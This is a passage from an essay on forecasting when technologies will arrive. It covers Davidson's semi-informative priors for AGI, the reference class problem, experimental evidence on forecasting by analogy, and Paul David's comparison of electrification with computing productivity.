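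Davidson considered simply counting researcher-years but rejected that method. If effort keeps growing at 10 per cent a year, the chance of success within the next ten years climbs towards 61 per cent and stays close to it, even after a thousand years of failure. He thought it unreasonable to remain so confident.

Davidson preferred to count each 1 per cent increase in total research effort as one trial. He based this on a standard economic model of research, in which the rate of progress is δ*LA*^φ. Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is less than 1, as the evidence suggests, *A* is proportional to a power of the total research done so far. Each 1 per cent increase in total research then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, however many researchers that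 takes. Davidson assumes each such improvement has the same chance of achieving the goal.

Under this count, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year. Growth must be faster than normal to make the forecast earlier than one based on calendar years. Davidson took 4.3 per cent a year as normal, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. If quantum computing grows at 10 per cent, each calendar year counts as about 2.3 normal ones. The same multiplier applies to the past years of failure, so the chance of success by 2036 is only 16 per cent.

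The choice between 16 and 39 per cent reflects the disagreement between Aaronson and his reader. The plain count fits the reader's view, and the proportional count, which allows for harder problems, is closer to Aaronson's. The economic evidence supports the proportional count for research in general, but it can't show which count is right for any one machine.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, argued for earlier dates in another way. If the number of people asking when a technology will arrive grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last doubling before it arrives. Someone asking today should therefore expect it to arrive soon. At 10 per cent annual growth, a doubling takes about seven years. But the argument assumes growth continues until the technology arrives. If researchers instead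 gave up at the height of their field's popularity, most of the people asking would have done so shortly before the field was abandoned, even though the technology had not arrived.

### The reference class problem

The expected median usually comes from a reference class, and every technology belongs to many classes. The standard example is the risk that an aircraft will crash. An analyst could use the record of all aircraft, of that model, or of that airline over the past ten years, and would get a different risk from each. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. More data would make the estimated frequency for each class more precise but wouldn't show which class to use.

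The table below applies the rule to quantum computing with seven possible medians, again counting calendar years from 1994. Some are single cases and others are averages, which I treat as medians for simplicity. The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from a study that Davidson used, by the research group AI Impacts. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year.

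| Source of the expected wait | Years | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, discovery to bomb | 7 | 20% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, research to factory | 25 | 15% |
| Agarwal and Bayus's products, invention to first sale | 30 | 14% |
| Eleven major achievements of science and engineering (Davidson) | 75 | 9% |
| Babbage's account to the transistor | 110 | 7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 169 | 5% |
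| Ambitious technologies, cautious estimate (Davidson) | 299 | 3% |

A forecaster could defend most of these rows, and the answers differ by a factor of seven. The two rows from Davidson concern the same kind of technology. His list of eleven achievements contains only successes, so he allowed for survivorship bias by using a much longer wait as a cautious estimate.

Davidson had the same difficulty with AGI and used four classes. He drew first-year chances of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He got less than 1 in 100 from how many high-impact technologies could plausibly arrive in one decade, and less than 1 in 130 from how often technology has transformed work and society. The fourth class, the conjectures, had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building a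 machine. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and described all the arguments for it as fairly weak.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including the number of years from a technology's inception to its realisation. The two examples were computers, from Babbage to Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what this class implied. The wait was about a hundred years in the first example and more than two thousand in the second. In his figures for AGI, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a probability of 8.9 per cent by 2036, and 1 in 2,000 gives 0.77 per cent. Starting the history of flight with Cayley, as in the previous section, would bring the two examples almost into agreement. So even after choosing a class, a forecaster can change the answer more than tenfold by choosing when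 a case begins.

### Averaging over the classes

Davidson responds by using several classes and averaging the results. The weights have to change as failures accumulate. Suppose that in 1994 a forecaster gave equal weight to a median wait of 10 years and one of 110. Averaging the two ten-year forecasts in the earlier table gives 13 per cent. But 32 straight failures would have had only a 24 per cent chance under the 10-year median, compared with 77 per cent under the 110-year median. After those failures, the weight on the shorter wait should fall from a half to just under a quarter, which lowers the average to 10 per cent.

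Davidson uses the example of a button to show that this step is necessary. Alex thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the button makes a sound half the time and a 50 per cent chance that it never does. He therefore gives the first press a 25 per cent chance of making a sound. If he never updates his weights on these two possibilities, he must give the second and third presses the same chance, which implies a 58 per cent chance of at least one sound in three presses. But his own beliefs imply that this chance cannot exceed 50 per cent. Someone could exploit the inconsistency by offering him a set of bets on which he is certain to lose money overall.

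For AGI, Davidson also averaged over different ways of counting. His central estimate for 2036 was 4 per cent counting calendar years, 8 per cent counting proportional increases in research, and 15 per cent counting proportional increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He gave an initial 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The combined figure was 8 per cent. When he varied his inputs, he got figures from 1 to 18 per cent.

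These 2021 figures deliberately leave out everything AI systems can do. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had learned each year only how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived.

Averaging does not remove the reference class problem, because somebody still has to choose the weights, and Davidson says he set his by intuition. The wide range expresses the uncertainty better than the 8 per cent does, and some of his academic reviewers objected to giving a single figure at all. One pointed out that a fair coin and a coin nobody knows anything about both get a probability of 50 per cent, although a cautious person might bet on them differently. The reviewer wanted a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and a rule for deciding with the whole set. This would keep information that an average loses,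 but it would not show which class is right either.

Another reviewer, the economist Robin Hanson, was concerned about how easily readers could check the reasoning. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers in which "key assumptions are scattered throughout". The complaint has some force, since the formula is one line long and nearly all of the answer depends on its inputs.

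### Whether the chance is ever constant

Other critics reject the model itself. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, one reader called the assumption of a constant chance "obvious nonsense". This reader argued that early attempts at an invention have practically no chance of success, but that success quickly becomes almost inevitable once the missing pieces arrive. Another commenter countered that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb, each about as likely to work as the last. The first reader replied that inventors had been making electric lights for most of the nineteenth century, and that Edison's trials came only at the end, when success was already close.

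The history of computing supports the critic. Suppose someone had applied the rule at the end of 1936, counting from Babbage's account of 1837 and starting with a median expected wait of 110 years. They would have put the chance of a general-purpose computer within ten years at 10/(110 + 99 + 10), or under 5 per cent. Even if they had started with a median of ten years, they would have put it at only 8 per cent. The Z3, the Harvard Mark I and ENIAC all appeared in that decade. One surprise doesn't refute a probability, but the rule could not reflect the fact that several engineers were about to start building.

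Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance starts near zero, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. When he adjusted both models to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, their yearly chances after about fifty years differed by less than a factor of two. But this result depends on not knowing how many steps remain. If a forecaster knows that two independent problems remain, and gives each an 11 per cent chance of being solved by 2036, the chance that both will be solved by then is about 1 per cent.

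Information about which problems remain is direct evidence about the target, and Davidson treats his result as a starting point for people who have such evidence. A chance of 11 per cent equals odds of 10 to 81. Suppose physicists obtain a laboratory result that is five times as likely if a fault-tolerant quantum computer will arrive by 2036 as if one will not. The odds become 50 to 81, and the chance rises to 38 per cent. Replacing a median wait of 110 years with one of 10 multiplies the odds by only 3.4, so a moderately informative experiment can matter more than the choice of past technology.

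Direct evidence can lower the estimate too. Davidson notes that someone who could see in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 should count those years as failures in advance, which cuts his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. He also considers the method of little use where people can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate it, as they did for decades with the number of transistors on a chip.

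## Experiments on whether analogies improve forecasts

Researchers have tested whether people who use past cases forecast better than people who ignore them, using forecasts of strikes, takeovers, film revenues and sales of electronics. In most of the tests, several past cases improved the forecasts, while a single case made little difference. None of the tests involved a wait as long as Babbage's.

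### Railways, rockets and a checklist

Scholars compared technologies carefully long before anyone tested the practice. In *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish for a NASA-funded project, historians and economists used the American railways as an analogy for space flight. They were more interested in economic and social effects than in timing.

Martino (1983), in *Technological forecasting for decision making*, teaches a procedure for such comparisons. The forecaster describes the source case and the target case on nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, ecological, and religious or ethical. The economic dimension, for example, covers what the technology costs and who will pay for it, and the managerial dimension covers whether anybody can run a project of that size. For each dimension, the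 forecaster asks whether the two cases are alike in the ways that affected the outcome. If they differ on something important, the forecaster has to allow for the difference or drop the source case. The forecaster applies the old outcome to the new technology only after making these checks. Martino also warns that people may know how the first case turned out and behave differently because of it.

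The checklist helps forecasters notice large differences between two cases. But it has no rule for weighting the dimensions, so two careful forecasters could fill it in identically and still disagree about the date.

### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, searched for evidence that any way of using analogies made forecasts more accurate, and found very little. In one marketing study, a procedure for predicting the results of sales promotions from past cases did no better than an expert buyer. Green and Armstrong therefore tested their own method, *structured analogies*, in which a person lists several source cases, rates how similar each is to the target, and derives a forecast from their outcomes by a fixed rule.

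Green and Armstrong emailed descriptions of eight real conflicts to specialists in conflict or forecasting, disguising the conflicts where necessary. In one, nurses threatened more strikes after other hospital staff had won big pay rises. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

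Some of the experts simply predicted an outcome. Others listed similar conflicts, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each conflict's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated conflict as the forecast. For example, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telephone company listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The expert matched the bank takeover to the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so that became the forecast.

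Experts' unaided forecasts were right 32 per cent of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies 46 per cent. The version published in 2007 gives the same figures. Structured analogies did better in all eight conflicts except the nurses' dispute. The next table covers everyone Green and Armstrong asked for analogies, including those who could not think of any.

| Similar conflicts the expert described | Forecasts | Correct |
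|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

Experts who remembered one analogous case were hardly more accurate than experts who remembered none. Accuracy was highest, at 60 per cent, among experts who described at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. But that figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so chance could have moved it by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

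The rule normally used only the closest case, so the better forecasts did not usually come from combining several. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases, accuracy was only 39 or 40 per cent. Experts who thought of several cases may have had a better one to choose from, or may have understood that kind of dispute better. Long experience does not seem to be the reason, since experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the rest.

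The comparison with unaided judgement also has weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and fewer people were willing to do the extra work of listing analogies. If an expert could think of no analogy, Green and Armstrong counted the forecast as unaided judgement. Moving these 44 forecasts to the analogy method would lower its accuracy from 46 to roughly 42 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of how accurate someone trying the method would be.

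The evidence for using a fixed rule is more persuasive. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted the analogies they had listed. Only 25 per cent of those predictions were right, while applying the rule to the same analogies would have got 45 per cent right. A companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found unaided experts little better than novices. Relying on the experts' confidence would not have helped either, since INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the forecasts experts were most confident about were right less often (28 per cent) than the others (41 per cent).

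Green got more accurate forecasts from role-playing than from analogies. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), students who acted out the conflicts predicted 62 per cent of the decisions correctly. Role-playing suits a dispute, where the outcome depends on what a few people decide, but it cannot be used to forecast a discovery, because students cannot act out one that nobody has made.

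### Sales of new electronics

Companies have a problem closer to technology timing when they launch a product and need to know how fast it will sell. Many use the Bass model, which assumes that some people buy a new product regardless of what others do and that others buy it because they see people using it. If *m* people will eventually buy the product and *Y* have bought it so far, the number of new buyers in the next year is

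(*p* + *qY*/*m*) × (*m* − *Y*).

Here *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures imitation. Suppose a million people will eventually buy, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4. In the first year 20,000 people buy. Once half the market has the product, the remaining 500,000 people buy at a rate of 0.22 (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 110,000 a year. Sales peak after about seven years. If *q* were 0.9, they would peak after about four, so a forecaster who takes *q* from an older product is also assuming that the new product's sales will follow similar timing.

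*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) tested 23 products that went on sale in the United States before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, as analogies for forecasting the sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. It measured similarity on thirteen attributes, including price, portability and whether people used the product mainly for entertainment. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's mean annual sales.

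| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 14% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| A regression on the products' attributes | 54% |

Useful analogies existed, since the best older product would have given an error of only 30 per cent, but measuring similarity did not identify it. Any advantage the most similar product had over a random one could have been due to chance, and there was no strong evidence that the three or five most similar products did better than three or five random ones.

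Using more products improved the forecasts, up to about five or six. Simple statistics can account for most of this. As with the four waits in the previous section, the typical error is proportional to √(1 + 1/*k*) if the *k* past cases vary independently. This factor is 1.41 for one product, 1.10 for five and 1.02 for all 23, so going from one product to five removes most of the avoidable error. The error that remains however many products are used comes from the new product's own peculiarities, which older products can't predict.

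In the conflict experiment, by contrast, the closest case alone did better than any combination of cases. Experts who had lived through a dispute may have known which similarities mattered, which can't be learned from thirteen attributes of a camcorder. One of the results could also be due to chance, since eight conflicts and 21 products are both small samples.

Averaging the older products could not correct an error they all shared. Goodwin and colleagues estimate that *q* was 0.485 higher for products launched after 1995, perhaps because the internet spread word of mouth faster or because prices fell more quickly. Few of the older products had a *q* as high as the newer ones. The researchers' regression underestimated *q* by 0.26 on average, and a forecaster could not have predicted the change from the data available in 1995.

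Errors in real forecasts would probably be even larger, because the researchers estimated the size of each market from later sales that a forecaster at launch could not have known. Every product was also already on sale, whereas a forecast for Babbage's engine would have had to predict how long it would take to reach that point.

### The outside view

Green and Armstrong retell a story from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. He asked his colleagues how long it would take to prepare their proposal for the ministry, and they guessed between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the most experienced of them about similar projects. About 40 per cent of the teams this man could remember had given up. None of the others had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

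Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, later called forecasting from the details of the project itself the *inside view* and forecasting from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. The projects the curriculum expert remembered were a better reference class than most histories of technology, because they included the failures. Still, this is only one case, and people retell it because the outside view was right.

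Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic. Those who had first thought about similar situations were less so, and were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. This is direct evidence that past cases can improve forecasts of how long something will take, though the task was short and of a familiar kind.

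Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a larger reference class worked better for private-equity investors, who buy and sell whole companies, than a few cases they already knew. In an exercise of this kind described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, investors expected a return of about 50 per cent on a current investment, then found that this was more than twice the return on the most similar investments. Because the investment had not finished, the exercise shows how optimistic they were compared with the record, but not which figure was closer to the actual return.

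Their second study, on film revenues, combined a reference class with similarity ratings and produced better forecasts than regression models. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says that people saw only a poster and a line or two about each new film, then rated its similarity to 40 others. Adding these ratings to the usual information, such as the budget, reduced the average error to 25 per cent. When Lovallo offered the method to the head of a studio, he said that his own forecasts were typically out by 100 per cent and that he had never used more than two comparable films. He still declined, because he did not want evidence that he should have chosen other films. The example given of a 100 per cent error is a film forecast to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million. That is an error of 50 per cent of the forecast, so the improvement may be smaller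 than Lovallo's story suggests.

Planners have adopted the outside view more readily. Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting for public works in 2005, and Lovallo says that the British government requires it for transport projects. These planners can use records of many finished roads and railways, while a forecaster of a new kind of computer has far fewer cases.

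### How people choose their cases

Without a procedure, people tend to use the first plausible case they think of. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

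The first case to come to mind often resembles the target only on the surface. Psychologists distinguish surface similarity (what two situations look like) from structural similarity (how they work). Gray and Holyoak (2021) describe a classic experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. People had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Some had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that attacked at the same time. The doctor can use the same plan, aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

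In the laboratory, people seldom make this kind of connection without a hint, according to Bearman, Ball and Ormerod. An army and a hospital have little in common on the surface, so one doesn't readily bring the other to mind. Someone thinking about quantum computers will remember Babbage's machine more easily than extreme ultraviolet lithography because it was also a computer, but that similarity has no obvious bearing on how long quantum computers will take to develop.

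Experts may do better than these experiments suggest, because Bearman and colleagues report that, in studies of real work, experts often use analogies from their own field without prompting. People can also learn to see the structure. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), people who read two similar stories did better if they also read a plain statement of their underlying principle, and a 2023 replication found the same. This is a reason to collect several cases and write down what supposedly caused each wait.

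The opposite mistake is to reach a conclusion and then find a case to fit it. Green and Armstrong suspect that most people stop searching as soon as they find an analogy that supports their forecast. In *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, a law review article, sceptical legal theorists go further. They argue that any two things are alike in some respect, as a green hat is like a green truck, so a person must decide which likenesses count before calling two things similar. If the sceptics are right, the analogy only expresses a judgement the person made on other grounds.

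People may not notice they are doing either of these things. Day and Gentner (2007) found signs that readers drew conclusions about a new text from a similar one they had read earlier, apparently without meaning to. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which the first analogy still dominated people's judgement after they had seen a better one. Lovallo, too, recommends agreeing on the reference cases before anyone works out the answer, although someone who already knows how long the famous cases took can still guess which list will give a long wait.

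Language models might help forecasters search for analogies. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* compares eight of them with 199 people on a task based on the tumour experiment, with two source stories and two business problems. The people often overlooked a useful analogy. The models found more of them but were worse at matching each story to the right problem, so the researchers suggest that models should propose cases and people should choose among them. That seems sensible for technology forecasting too, but the researchers built a correct match into each problem and did not ask for predictions. Newer models may also be better at matching.

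### Checking old technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy of technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues tested old predictions about technology by checking whether the predicted events had taken place and how close they came to the predicted dates. Of nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

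Experts, however, had the largest share of predictions come true by the time of the study, regardless of whether the predicted date was right. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This resembles the distinction between the possibility claim and the duration claim, and it suggests that someone can judge the first well without judging the second well. They also found that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too late as too early, so forecasts can't be corrected simply by adjusting for general optimism.

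Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018) is more encouraging about long horizons. Experts judged how far predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had come true. Overall accuracy was quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects. But rating how closely a description fits the present is a more lenient test than comparing predicted and actual dates. A forecast that sensors will be smaller and cheaper in 25 years can score well even if nobody estimated how long a particular advance would take.

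The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that whether people can act on a forecast is a better measure of its success than accuracy. This standard is reasonable for a government deciding what to prepare for, but a forecast based on a persuasive analogy could meet it even if its predicted date was wrong by decades.

Neither scoring study shows how well historical analogies perform compared with other methods. Forecasts based on analogies would be hard to separate out, because an expert may have an old technology in mind without mentioning it. O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook excerpt, states that it is unclear where analogies belong in a standard list of methods that includes expert opinion, trend extrapolation and scenarios.

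### From strikes and cameras to decades of waiting

Using several cases probably also helps with forecasts of long waits, because independent errors would cancel out for engines and aeroplanes as well as for video recorders. Fixing the rule in advance should help there too, because a forecaster can easily find a past technology to fit any date.

The gains in accuracy may not carry over to forecasts based on Babbage's engine. The options in Green and Armstrong's study described decisions, such as whether a takeover would succeed, but not their timing. Their most accurate experts also had first-hand knowledge of the closest case, and nobody today has first-hand knowledge of Babbage's workshop. Goodwin and colleagues did forecast timing, but their older products gave misleading values of *q* after a gap of only a decade or two. The world has changed far more since 1837, so a reference class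 of nineteenth-century inventions would have the same problem, however many it included.

Forecasters of a new technology often cannot assume that it is possible, as Buehler's students could with their assignment. The tests on sales and films also leave out anything that never reached the market. To repeat the conflict experiment with forecasts that span decades, researchers would need analogies that experts chose decades ago, for machines that later failed as well as those that worked.

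## Analogies used to time computers' economic effects and AI

In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used the history of electric power to explain why computers had not yet made the American economy more productive. His comparison covered decades, unlike the forecasts in the experiments, and enough time has passed to check it. Other writers have since used electricity to predict how soon AI will change the economy, and Babbage's engine to explain why AI took so long to work.

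### Dynamos and computers

David was answering a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had posed in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that American output per hour worked grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1 per cent a year after that, although businesses were buying more and more computers.

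David replied that electricity had been just as slow. According to History News Network, he noted that shops had electric light bulbs by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In a passage that Triplett quotes, David says that manufacturing productivity did not benefit until the early 1920s, "four decades after the first central power station opened for business". Even then, electricity drove only slightly more than half of factory machinery.

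David traced the delay to the way factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), factories first used electric motors for "group drive", in which a large motor turned a section of shafting that ran a group of machines. The factory kept its shafts and layout, so it gained little. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so owners could remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Most of the gain came from this reorganisation. But few owners would scrap a working steam factory to get it, so they waited until the old plant wore out or business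 was good enough to encourage them to build.

In the 1920s many manufacturers built new factories. The electrified share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in that decade, after some thirty years of growth below 1 per cent. Devine (1983) estimates that growth in output per hour rose from 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 to 3.1 per cent after.

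David expected computers to follow a similar course, because firms would have to reorganise their work around them too. Productivity growth did not pick up much for several years. Then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth in output per hour rose from 0.7 per cent in 1994 to 3.1 per cent in 1998 and 4.3 per cent in 2002. The economist Dan Sichel dates the change to 1995 and gives averages of 1.6 per cent a year before then, 3.2 per cent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.7 per cent afterwards.

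### Whether David's timing was right

David's dates imply a good forecast or a bad one, depending on how a forecaster aligns the histories of electrification and computing. The productivity surge of 1919–29 came 38 to 48 years after the first power stations. Triplett, writing in 1998, says that commercial computers were about 45 years old, so they went on sale in about 1952. Adding 38 to 48 years gives a surge between 1990 and 2000. David and Wright instead align the histories by extent of use, and say that the American economy was about as computerised in the late 1980s as its factories had been electrified at the beginning of the century.

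| How the histories are lined up | Electricity | Computers | Implied productivity surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| By years on the market | Power stations, 1881 | Commercial computers, about 1952 | 1990–2000 |
| By extent of use | Factories, about 1900 | Whole economy, late 1980s | About 2007–2017 |

The actual surge, from 1995 to 2004, fits the top row fairly well. Growth was slow in the years given in the bottom row. David and Wright's alignment gives the worse forecast, even though they had a better reason for it, since a technology's effects should depend more on how many people use it than on its age.

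David did not offer a date. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989), an earlier and longer version of his argument, already stressed that the move from one technology to another depends on particular events and choices. He and Wright later wrote that the history of electricity could show only that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. It could not show that a surge must come, how fast computers would spread, or what path they would follow. Aaronson uses Babbage to make a similar point, that a delay so far is weak evidence that nothing will happen. David was right on that modest claim, but people who read a timetable into his paper were making a riskier prediction than he had.

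Events unrelated to motors also contributed to the surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labour just as electric power was getting cheaper. In Britain, where factories were also electrifying, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year even in its best period, 1924–37. David and Wright suggest that American schools and managers were better prepared for the new factories. A forecaster who had used British electrification as the analogy would have expected a much smaller effect from computers.

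### Triplett's objection

Jack Triplett, a former chief economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, thought electricity was a poor guide to computers because their prices had changed so differently. The price of computing power had fallen more than two thousandfold in about 45 years, or roughly 15 per cent a year, whereas electricity prices began to fall only in the technology's fourth decade. The price of electric lighting fell by more than 85 per cent between 1883 and 1920, but two thirds of that drop came from better bulbs rather than cheaper power.

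The difference in price changed the order in which people found uses for the two technologies. Water power stayed cheaper than electricity for a mill that already stood beside a stream, so electricity first went into new uses, such as factories built away from water, and replaced old equipment much later. Computers became cheap so fast that offices soon used them to replace mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, and new uses came afterwards. Triplett expected each further use to be worth less than the last, because people computerise the most valuable tasks first. As a student he had queued to use the computer, but by 1998 the one on his desk was idle until he needed it.

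David (1999), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, rejected the criticism and offered further evidence for the parallel. He and Wright later pointed out that small factory motors spread between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers grew as a share of business equipment. But they warned on the same page that statistical resemblances like this one are usually coincidences.

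Triplett's objection seems to me about half right. David attributed the delay to owners waiting for old equipment to wear out and to the time it took to reorganise work. Falling computer prices largely removed the first obstacle, since firms did not keep mechanical calculators for thirty years to recover their cost. They did much less to speed up reorganisation, because a firm can buy a computer quickly and still need years to change who does what.

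The evidence on what caused the rise after 1995 is mixed too. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2006), in *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity*, found that making and using information technology were the main source of the gains from 1995 to 2000, while other factors mattered more from 2000 to 2004. Gains in *making* computers fit David's mechanism poorly, because an industry that makes better chips raises national productivity even if its customers don't reorganise their work.

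Triplett also reviews a simpler explanation for the gains from *using* computers. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its growth rate. If computers account for 1 per cent of costs and their stock grows by 20 per cent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth, about what economists measured at the time. If their share doubles and the stock keeps growing at the same rate, they add 0.4 points. The effect would therefore have started small and arrived late even if every firm had used its computers perfectly from the start.

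Computers did raise productivity after a delay of decades. Reorganisation probably explains some of the delay, but the surge would look much the same if reorganisation had mattered little. David's analogy also did not predict how soon the surge would end. The gains of the 1920s began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer surge lasted about a decade. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2014) found that the slowdown began before the recession and was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) also found that the extra boost had gone, but that information technology was still contributing significantly to growth.

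### Neural networks and the hardware they needed

David wrote about computers that already worked. For most of its history, AI did not work well enough to be worth much, so a forecaster had to ask when machines would gain an ability before asking how far it would spread. Hooker (2020) uses Babbage in *The Hardware Lottery* to explain why one approach to AI took so long. In her terms, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, not because it is better than its rivals. Her early example of a losing idea is the Analytical Engine. She attributes its failure partly to imprecise parts, though the Science Museum's rebuild had already cast doubt on that explanation.

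Hooker's main example is the neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections change as it learns from examples. Networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963 and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Researchers introduced a kind of network suited to images in 1982 and combined it with backpropagation in 1989. Yet most AI researchers did not take deep networks, those with many layers, seriously until the 2010s.

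Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is bad at this because it works through its instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single channel. A graphics processor, or GPU, does many simple multiplications at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

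Aaronson has said much the same of neural networks, which are a better example than the Analytical Engine of an idea held back by hardware. Researchers tried to build deep networks and got them working when they moved to different hardware, whereas Babbage hardly tried to build his machine and few people wanted it. Software was also an obstacle. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured, suited logical rules but made networks awkward to write, and that convenient software for networks appeared only in the 2000s.

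The length of the wait is as uncertain as Babbage's. The successes of 2012 came 49 years after the first version of backpropagation, but only 23 years after the combination of 1989. Some people knew what was missing, since a collection of essays in the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, meaning very many calculations at the same time. But they had no way to know that teenagers' demand for better video games would pay for it, and the purpose-built machines of the 1980s and 1990s mostly failed for lack of customers. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which makes it difficult to identify the ideas that still lack suitable hardware.

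### What past AI forecasts got wrong

Forecasters of AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed.

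Luke Muehlhauser, in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated even that. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow problem, rather than human-level AI.

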